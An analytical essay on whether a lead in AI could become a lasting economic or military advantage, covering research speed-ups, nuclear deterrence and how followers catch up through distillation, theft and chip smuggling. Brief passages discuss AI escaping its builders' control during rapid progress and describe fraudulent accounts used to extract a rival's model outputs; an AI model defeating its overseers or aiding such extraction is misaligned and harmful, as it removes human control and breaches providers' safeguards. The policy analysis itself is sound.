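*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace research computing. In its baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so more and better AI researchers could keep progress accelerating with the same chips. In its other model, which accounts for the rising cost of experiments at the scale of the largest systems, they are strong complements, so extra researchers achieve little without more chips. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their data are limited, so the study clarifies the disagreement more than it resolves it.

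Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. They give the same answer to the objection that training a new system takes months. Their reply is convincing if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, which need less computing power as algorithms improve. It is weaker if each new idea has to be tried at the scale of the best current model, because such a test may use most of a developer's chips however efficient the algorithms are.

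If computing power is the bottleneck, a lead in software will not reinforce itself, but a lead in chips still might. The chip feedback loop, Sytsma's hardware route, is slower than the software loop and easier for a follower to interrupt.

### Measured speed-ups in 2026

AI is already accelerating AI research. From August to October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied this at Anthropic. According to Globaia, a website that summarises the assessment, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the rate had been 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, mostly because AI helped human researchers. AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

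OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI's computing power had also grown substantially. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little of the high-level planning. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck, and says that computing power may matter more as other obstacles disappear.

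These mostly measure activity, and the effect on progress is hard to measure cleanly. METR (2026) called the results of its own experiment with software developers unreliable, partly because more developers were refusing to take part in a study that required them to work without AI. METR thinks these refusals made the measured benefit too low.

Faster progress does not by itself prove a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI dates a 90 per cent acceleration in its capabilities index to April 2024, when AI was far less useful to researchers than it is now.

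Whether a lead persists depends on whether the leader speeds up more than its rivals. Under Sytsma's assumptions about copying, doubling only the leader's software progress would widen the technology ratio by about 19 per cent a year. The same speed-up on both sides would give the leader no such advantage. OpenAI and METR each studied a single company, so their results do not show whether a developer with slightly better models also gets a larger speed-up. Without that comparison, the sign of *a* remains unknown.

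### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A lead could also reinforce itself through the whole economy. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that this feedback could give a country a decisive strategic advantage without any aggression. He calls the argument speculative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leading country.

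When two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative size stays constant. Davidson expects AGI to change this, because a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger, so the larger economy would pull away. Most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth this much.

For example, if growth rates stay proportional to the size of the economy, an economy that starts at 2 and initially grows by 2 per cent a year will pull away from one that starts at 1 and initially grows by 1 per cent. The larger economy goes from twice the size of the smaller one to 6 times its size after 40 years and about 50 times after 49. Shortly afterwards the formula gives it infinite output, so in reality some limit would have to intervene.

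Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output. The United States may be able to reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

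No country makes everything it needs, and cutting off trade would be expensive, above all in semiconductors. Davidson thinks a leader could cut trade gradually, or threaten to cut it to get better terms. If economies were doubling every year or faster, a temporary loss might seem worth accepting.

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. Davidson imagines an American AI showing German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories. The machines, and much of the knowledge of how to make them, would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that make the United States richer. Davidson thinks that would take a large, coordinated effort, perhaps by an alliance against authoritarian states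 or by a small group that had seized power.

A reader disagreed in a comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong. The reader argued that once AI does all the research, no human would hold the important secrets, so leaks and human spying would almost stop. Even a small nation could then outgrow the world, the reader said, if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and faced no attack or severe embargo. This answers the worry about stolen research well, but it does not address the case of the German factory, where technology spreads through sales that the leader's own companies want to make.

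Davidson also considers whether members of a winning bloc would fear being outgrown in turn. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. That fear might hold back a loose alliance, but a single country has a government that can stop part of it from breaking away.

A single company would find it harder to outgrow the world. In Davidson's example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI has nine months to turn $1 trillion of physical capital into more than the $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns, so its machines would have to double in number every month. Davidson originally thought this unlikely because he estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, but he later judged it more plausible if a software intelligence explosion had come first.

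Even a country that outgrew the rest would eventually reach the limits of technology, and others could then catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could keep its advantage by claiming resources that nobody owns yet, such as the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the earth. If a country with 90 per cent of world output took 90 per cent of the resources in the solar system, its share would no longer depend on staying ahead in technology. Claims in proportion to output would only preserve an existing lead. Claiming resources would create dominance only if being first, or somewhat richer, let a country take far more than its share, and Davidson leaves open whether it would.

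## Turning an AI lead into military dominance

A wide lead in AI or income does not by itself bring military dominance, because a nuclear-armed state can resist a much stronger one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) discusses a US government project to dominate AI, and lists turning its lead into a decisive advantage as a separate difficulty from keeping the lead.

### From better AI to lasting dominance

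The conversion has five steps, and the rival can respond at each of them.

| Step | What the leader needs | What the rival can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| New capability | AI that can do something useful in war that the rival's AI cannot | Copy, steal or rediscover the method |
| Weapon or cyber tool | A design that works against real defences | Repair its weak points |
| Deployment at scale | Factories, materials and trained forces | Build countermeasures and more of its existing weapons |
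| Disarming the rival | Near-certainty that no nuclear retaliation will follow | Hide, move and multiply its nuclear forces |
| Keeping the rival down | Lasting control over its AI research and chips | Rebuild in secret |

Any lead is enough for the first step. After that, the lead needed depends on how long the conversion takes and how fast the rival reacts. Suppose the leader is six months ahead in AI, and each side needs 24 months to turn a new capability into a deployed weapon. The leader has the weapon in month 24 and the rival in month 30, so the leader has it alone for six months. But if the rival notices the programme in month 6 and needs a year to build a countermeasure, the countermeasure is ready in month 18, before the weapon exists. If the weapon is instead a cyber tool that takes three months to make, the leader has it in month 3 and the rival in month 9, so a countermeasure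 ready in month 18 comes too late.

A short lead is therefore most dangerous when the leader can use it through software alone. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon expects delays for almost any new weapon, because engineering, production and training take time. He thinks the largest military gains may go to the state that best uses AI to improve its defence industry. A state slightly behind in AI could then be ahead in weapons if it builds them faster.

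The last step, holding rivals back, is hard to make permanent. Bombing a rival's data centres would slow it down, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that better chips and algorithms, and training spread over many sites, will eventually make large data centres unnecessary for going beyond today's frontier. They are criticising a proposal that states deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage, but their argument applies equally to a leader trying to hold a follower back. Lasting control would require inspections or occupation, which a nuclear power can refuse unless the leader has already disarmed it.

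### Why months might be enough

In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), Aschenbrenner argues that an AI lead of one to three years could be as decisive militarily as the coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition, which he estimates was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a much shorter lead in AI could be enough because he expects billions of automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

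At a century of progress per decade, a lead of two or three years would give an advantage of 20 to 30 years. For a three-month lead to give the same advantage, progress would have to be 80 to 120 times as fast as normal. Aschenbrenner's remark that "mere months could be decisive" applies only to a rapid intelligence explosion, in which a few months separate roughly human-level AI from AI far beyond it. He suggests that the first superintelligences might then be enough for military dominance even before anyone deploys them widely, for example by shutting down the other side's forces through hacking.

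The Gulf War is weaker evidence than it looks, because the coalition had already built its weapons and trained its forces, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Faster research shortens the first two steps much more than the third. Aschenbrenner answers that robots will multiply factories as well, but he says this could take up to a decade, which is a different claim from dominance within months.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2019 that gradual progress could also end in dominance. He reasoned that since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year lead has probably been enough to defeat everyone else. If AI speeds up progress 10 to 100 times, the lead needed falls to between three years and about four months. Technology companies often have leads of that size, and one of them might keep its discoveries secret long enough.

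Kokotajlo later withdrew this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (a soft takeoff is gradual progress, and DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas and the rival gains 50 ideas a year, so it needs two years to catch up. If everyone progresses ten times as fast, the rival needs only about ten weeks.

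A lead in time lasts if each side relies on its own discoveries. Kokotajlo compares the rivals to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Public discoveries are like a strong wind that pushes both cars. If the wind provides 90 per cent of the acceleration, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in time shrinks greatly.

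Kokotajlo still thinks that faster progress reduces the lead a state or company needs, and that one company doing 30 per cent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. But he told one reader that the correction leads to nearly the opposite of his original conclusion, because dominance becomes less likely the more widely progress is distributed. When another reader asked whether military dominance might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, Kokotajlo agreed that it might. Even then, faster progress helps the leader only if it adds to the 100 secret ideas, because the leader stays exactly 100 ahead if all the new ideas are public.

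### Why one step ahead may not be enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum number successive levels of AI capability 1, 2, 3 and so on. They suggest that dominance may require a gap of many levels, such as level 30 against level 15. They write that advocates of racing seem to imagine a level at which AI gives its owner dominance over anyone just one level below.

Several obstacles could prevent such a gap. On one view, military strength depends mainly on having many important weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics limits how fast better AI can produce them. Each advance at the frontier may also be harder than the last, which would make following easier than leading. A rival that still falls behind can steal the leading model, and one that expects to lose permanently can sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

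An intelligence explosion might open a large gap before any of this could stop it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that very fast progress also makes people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no government would hold the advantage. This risk lowers the expected value of winning, but a government that kept control might still dominate.

They consider none of these points conclusive and lower the expected benefit of racing only modestly. In their table, the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, so racing is no longer clearly better if the rival holds back. They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes, but the ranking depends on how far the payoff falls. If it fell only to 3.5, racing alone would still beat mutual restraint. Their table lowers payoffs for the added danger of racing only when both sides race. Their case would be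 stronger if they also counted that danger when one side races alone.

### A curve that flattens and a curve with a threshold

The value of a six-month lead depends on how usable power grows as AI improves. Each further step ahead may add less usable power than the last, or better AI may add little until it reaches a threshold and then add a lot.

To compare the two curves, we can measure AI in months of progress from a common starting point, and the military power it provides on a scale from 0 to 100. On the flattening curve, every 12 months of progress closes half the remaining distance to 100. On the threshold curve, power is 0 until month 48 and 100 from then on. The follower is always six months behind the leader.

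| Progress of follower and leader | Flattening curve: power of each | Leader's advantage | Threshold curve: power of each | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 18 months | 50.0 and 64.6 | 14.6 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 36 and 42 months | 87.5 and 91.2 | 3.7 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 44 and 50 months | 92.1 and 94.4 | 2.3 | 0 and 100 | 100 |
| 60 and 66 months | 96.9 and 97.8 | 0.9 | 100 and 100 | 0 |

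On the flattening curve, the same lead gives less advantage every year. On the threshold curve, it gives no advantage until the leader reaches month 48. The leader then has a decisive advantage for six months, and loses it after that unless it has used the time to stop the follower. A two-week lead would give the same advantage, but only two weeks to use it.

There is little reason to expect such a jump in conventional war. Fearon thinks the first state to exploit AI on the battlefield may be able to seize or hold disputed territory, as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, but he doesn't consider this particularly new. A threshold is more plausible when the aim is to disarm a nuclear power, because partial success is worth little.

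For example, suppose a rival has ten missile submarines, and an attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one. If that chance is 50 per cent, the attacker destroys all ten about 0.1 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent, this rises to 35 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, to 90 per cent. Tracking can therefore improve for years without making an attack safe, until a small further gain greatly increases the chance of destroying all ten.

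### Could AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

Nuclear deterrence rests on a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. It protects even weak states. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but Fearon considers its nuclear forces enough to make it quite secure against invasion. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He likens a serious conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more.

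In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed AI's effect on this balance. They described three ways to defeat a second strike: destroying all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, and stopping the missiles in flight.

**Finding the weapons.** Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, the ocean is vast and noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other. AI might help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, satellites and underwater drones, but Winter-Levy argues that states can jam sensors and deploy decoys, and that an attacker has to find every submarine at the same moment. Each can carry as many as 200 warheads,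 so a single survivor could make victory meaningless. He cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

Mobile missiles on land are also hard to find, since their launchers keep moving and can hide in tunnels or under bridges. But hidden forces can become vulnerable for a time. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Tracking submarines alone, however, would not have let the United States destroy the rest of the Soviet arsenal.

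**Disabling command systems.** Superhuman hacking might stop a launch order from getting through. Fearon expects states to respond by isolating their command systems more thoroughly from outside networks. He also notes that the disruption would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications returned.

Pimpale (2026) argues the opposite in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, based on the cost of missile defense. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender loses the competition unless it is more than ten times as rich as its rival. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the rival spends ten times as much on each new missile as the leader spends to stop it. The leader could then afford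 tens of thousands of interceptors, along with satellites to track submarines and mobile launchers. Pimpale thinks this could make a disarming strike realistic by the mid-2030s.

The numbers do not support this conclusion. Pimpale expects AI to reduce military costs by about a factor of ten, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million and make the two sides' costs equal. Reaching $100,000 would take a factor of 100. Pimpale's evidence from two rocket companies suggests that even a factor of ten is ambitious. The direct cost of their products is 31 to 51 per cent of their spending, and the rest goes to research and administration. Even if AI eliminated all research and administration spending, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. Pimpale argues that much of the direct cost is office work too, and that AI would also make components cheaper, since an instrument that sells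 for over $100,000 may contain parts worth a few thousand. Larger savings are therefore possible, but they depend on AI changing the whole supply chain.

Fearon objects to both disarming strikes and missile defence because nobody can test them under real conditions. Thousands of uncertain steps have to go right the first time, against an opponent who is trying to make them go wrong. Nuclear weapons can also be delivered without missiles. He doubts that AI could even estimate the chance of success reliably. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the location of all China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

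This is the stronger case if progress is gradual. The attacker has to do several tasks almost perfectly at once, while the defender needs only a few surviving weapons and has time to adapt. A very fast takeoff weakens the argument by removing much of that time, and Lalwani accepts that it could change the answer. Physical limits would remain, since even a superintelligence has to get sensors into the ocean and interceptors into orbit. Fearon concedes that highly effective mind control would defeat deterrence, though he considers it fanciful. It is too strong to claim either that nuclear deterrence will survive any possible AI or that a lead of a few months would end it.

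### A lead that the leader must use or lose

A temporary advantage can be dangerous even if neither side wants conquest. Suppose the leader could disarm its rival today with a 95 per cent chance of success, and expects the rival to have the same ability in six months. Suppose also that a failed strike would be as disastrous for the leader as a successful strike by the rival. If the leader cares only about avoiding that disaster, it does better to strike now if it thinks the rival has more than a 5 per cent chance of attacking successfully later.

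The rival can foresee this. If it expects to be at the leader's mercy within months, it has a reason to attack the leader's AI programme before then, despite the risk of a wider war. The leader can foresee that too, which gives it a reason to hide its progress or attack first. On the threshold curve, the danger of an attack begins well before month 48, while the leader's military advantage is still zero.

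Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely, because leaders would rarely see a gain worth the risk. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. In another chapter of the same volume, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that beliefs matter more than real capabilities. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain dominance may still resort to sabotage, cyberattacks or missile strikes. But Mueller notes that China might prefer to let the United States go first and then copy its AI, in which case attacking American laboratories would be counterproductive.

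States can reduce the temptation by making their own forces harder to destroy. In the example above, if better protection lowers the chance of a successful attack later from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the leader no longer gains by striking. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States take a similar approach by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against AI-enabled weapons, so that the country could avoid disaster however AGI develops. This approach works better against gradual progress than against a sudden breakthrough that nobody has prepared for.

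### Why the case for racing also counts against it

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing assumes the first owner of superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that this would happen only if progress were extremely rapid and undermined nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, rivals would keep up through their own research and the spread of technology, or would see that they were losing and intervene. A state that races because it expects dominance is therefore betting that progress will be sudden.

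That kind of progress gives rivals the strongest reason to attack. A nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent may decide that a limited strike on data centres or chip factories is less dangerous than waiting. A rival that can spy on the project can steal the results and keep pace. Successful secrecy would prevent this, but it would also give the rival more reason to use force.

Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the leader to escape this danger, and find a problem with each. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the leader would have no reason to race either. The leader might conceal its progress, but a project this large would be hard to hide because of the energy, chips and researchers it needs. Or the rival might hold back because it thinks it can still win, but that would require a race so close that neither side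 can spare time for safety.

The same premise makes losing control of the AI both more likely and more harmful. Very rapid progress leaves little time to develop new methods of control, and an AI that could defeat the world's armies could also defeat the state that built it. Even if the state keeps control of the AI, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign powers. Katzke and Futerman therefore think an American victory could destroy the democracy the race was supposed to protect.

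These dangers do not always make restraint the better choice. In one of their examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. If the United States cares only about survival, it will build. It would hold back if inspections could reduce the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent.

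The argument is a convincing warning to those who expect sudden dominance, because they cannot assume that their rivals will watch passively. It is less effective against someone who wants a moderate lead for ordinary military or economic reasons. Katzke and Futerman recognise this, and distinguish a race to superintelligence from an effort to preserve a general technological advantage. Their argument also depends on rivals being able to recognise the danger and act in time. They could not do so if a breakthrough were quick and secret, though it would still carry the other two risks.

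### A leader that does not want to dominate

Kokotajlo points out that a state able to dominate the world might be too cautious or too ethical to do so. The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons after 1945 and did not use it to conquer the Soviet Union.

A leader's intention to hold back makes second place less frightening only if the rival believes it. Suppose winning is worth 100 to the rival, while losing is worth 90 if the leader leaves it alone and 0 if the leader dominates it. If the rival thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the leader will hold back, second place is worth 72 and the winner's advantage, W, is 0.28. If the leader's intentions are the same but the rival thinks the chance is only 20 per cent, second place is worth 18 and W is 0.82.

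Public statements by advocates of racing make trust harder. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's call for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" through AI. Both proposals would limit what a rival could do, though neither is a plan for conquest. Pimpale notes that a credible ability to disarm other states would give the leader enormous bargaining power even if it never disarmed anyone.

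A leader would therefore have to make a commitment that its rival could check and that would still hold under a later government. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war especially plausible if a state cannot credibly commit in advance not to use AGI for domination. A dominant winner could break such a commitment, just as it could break Tan's windfall clause.

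## How followers catch up and what slows them

A follower does not need the winner's promises if it can get the technology without the winner's consent. There are several ways to do this in AI, though none provides all of the technology.

| Channel | What the follower gets | What it does not get | What it must already have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and new staff | Methods, and experience of what fails | A trained model | Engineers, chips for a full training run |
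| Proof that a result is possible | A target worth funding | The method | Researchers, chips for experiments |
| Open weights | A finished model to run and adapt | The training data, and the skill to build a successor | Chips to run it |
| Distillation | Selected skills of a stronger model | Its full range, and anything its owner keeps private | A good model of its own, well-chosen questions, chips for training |
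| Theft | Weights or methods, even unreleased ones | The leader's later progress | Chips, and engineers who can use stolen methods |
| Falling cost | An older level of ability for less money | The current frontier | Time, and access to better methods |

### Ideas and the people who carry them

Developers publish some of their methods, and researchers take what they know to new employers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how much this helps a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power, or compute. Some followers are even further behind. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

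Shared knowledge closes a gap only if the follower benefits more than the leader. If both adopt the same technique, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold. Leading laboratories also read their rivals' papers, and can outbid those rivals for staff. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Governments have sometimes tried to stop skilled people from leaving. Britain tried this with its steam engineers during the Industrial Revolution and largely failed, according to *Diffuse and Democratize* (Masoud, 2026).

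Knowing that something works can save a follower years of doubt. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. The team knew only the outline of the design, and its version scored about 80 per cent on one measure of accuracy, against 90 per cent for the original. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its version, R1, with about a tenth as much compute as OpenAI used for o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

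However, a follower that learned every detail of a new model on the day of its release would still have to train its own model. Epoch AI assumes this takes three months, during which the leader keeps advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not replaced their own research.

### Finished models, released or stolen

An open-weight release also lets the follower skip the training run. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and promised to publish its weights eleven days later, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Anyone with enough chips can run and modify such a model, but the weights do not include the data or the experience that went into making it.

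Open models now help American developers too, because the strongest ones are Chinese. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers are building products on them. The American company Thinking Machines used text generated by an earlier Kimi model to start fine-tuning its own model, according to Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. But companies can choose to withhold their models at any time. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps the best ones private.

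Stealing a leader's weights would give a follower the same thing as an open release, except that the model could be one the leader never meant to share. It would be the fastest way to catch up, but the stolen model would become outdated as the leader improved. Stolen methods stay useful for longer but take more work to use, because the follower still has to train a model. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a case of this second kind, in which US prosecutors in 2024 charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

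### Learning from a rival's answers

In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers many questions and a developer trains a "student" model on the answers. How much the student learns depends partly on its size. DeepSeek trained several versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on outputs from its R1 model, and Epoch AI compares their scores on AIME, a hard mathematics contest; MATH, a set of mostly easier competition problems; and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

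| Model | Active parameters (billions) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student gets 86 per cent of its teacher's score on MATH but only 36 per cent on AIME. On GPQA it scores little above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Distilled models may also do worse on tasks outside the tests their developers targeted. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it.

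Collecting the answers takes little time. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was gathering answers from its Claude models, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to the new one, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

That statement, from February 2026, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September three US security agencies named the same companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese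 developers disputed this, saying that better engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

China's Commerce Ministry answered in July that the accusations lacked any actual evidence. It pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases and said that many US companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET). In September it threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*.

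The denial is hard to accept in full. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. Some of the papers describe training on answers from OpenAI's models. Anthropic also says it traced some of the accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers.

But the number of exchanges does not measure how much the models improved. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert says a data set for this kind of training usually has around a million prompts (*How distillation is used today*). Anthropic counted 13 million exchanges with MiniMax and 3.4 million with Moonshot, but only about 150,000 with DeepSeek. Claude's answers could therefore have been a large part of MiniMax's training data, while DeepSeek's total looks more like a small experiment, unless DeepSeek collected much more without Anthropic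 noticing.

The most specific charge is also doubtful. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). According to an October 2026 article on AI licensing in the legal publication Lawfare, Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, and a US export-control order kept it off the market from 12 June to 1 July. K3 came out on 16 July, so Moonshot had less than three weeks of access to Fable before the release. Moonshot may well have collected Fable's answers in that time, but Lambert thinks training on them probably had no effect on K3.

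Lambert also argues that distillation matters less than it used to. It gives a model a good start in a new subject, but developers now get more of the final performance from reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, likewise thinks that losing access to American models would not massively hamper Chinese laboratories. Chinese developers distilled American models on a large scale and probably saved time and compute by doing so, but nobody has shown that their progress depends on it.

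### Yesterday's frontier gets cheaper

A follower can also catch up by waiting for AI software to become more efficient. If efficiency doubles every six months, as Eth and Davidson estimate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can reach the leader's present level in about 20 months, provided it learns of the better methods. If distillation cuts the compute required by another factor of three, the wait falls to about 10 months. Chinese models have trailed the leading models by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, perhaps because the strongest Chinese developers have more than a tenth of the leaders' training compute.

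A follower cannot reach the frontier by waiting, because training frontier models keeps getting more expensive. Masoud cites estimates that the cost of training leading models has been rising two- to threefold a year.

### Fewer and dearer chips

Every channel in the first table requires chips, which is why the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how much computing power China has obtained anyway, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

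| Source of compute | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14 per cent of the world's supply. The largest source, rented chips, is also the least certain. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use them for large training runs, because of delays in communicating with distant data centres. A reader replied that these delays do not prevent training, and that rules on sending Chinese users' data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

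The controls have raised costs without cutting off supply. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60 per cent more than it would without sanctions, so the same budget buys about 38 per cent less. At the rate of software progress assumed above, making up the difference takes about four months. Losing all the rented chips in the table would reduce China's compute by about 36 per cent and would also set it back about four months.

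Washington is now trying to stop the renting. Chinese-owned companies already needed a licence to buy these chips for use in other countries, as the US export-control agency stated in May (BIS, 2026). A rule issued on 16 November requires data centres and chip exporters to check who owns and controls their customers. It also requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). But American policy has not been consistent. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows exports of some chips to China, up to half the quantity of the same product sold for use in the United States.

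A four-month delay does not grow by itself, but it will grow if China's chip supply falls further behind each year. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026 and perhaps 1 per cent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. A fall from 4 to 1 per cent would add about a year to the delay for a developer that could use only Huawei's chips.

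In a May 2026 paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued that tighter controls on chips and distillation could help democracies lock in their lead. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticises the company for unfounded confidence in its opinions. The figures above support the claim that controls delay China. Locking in a lead would require the delay to keep growing, which depends on Chinese chip production and on whether AI speeds up AI research.

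### What a follower cannot see

A follower can distill a model only if it can get answers from that model. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. This denied rivals its answers for about two months, until Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that withholding such models would temporarily set back some Chinese laboratories. It would hurt independent companies most, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

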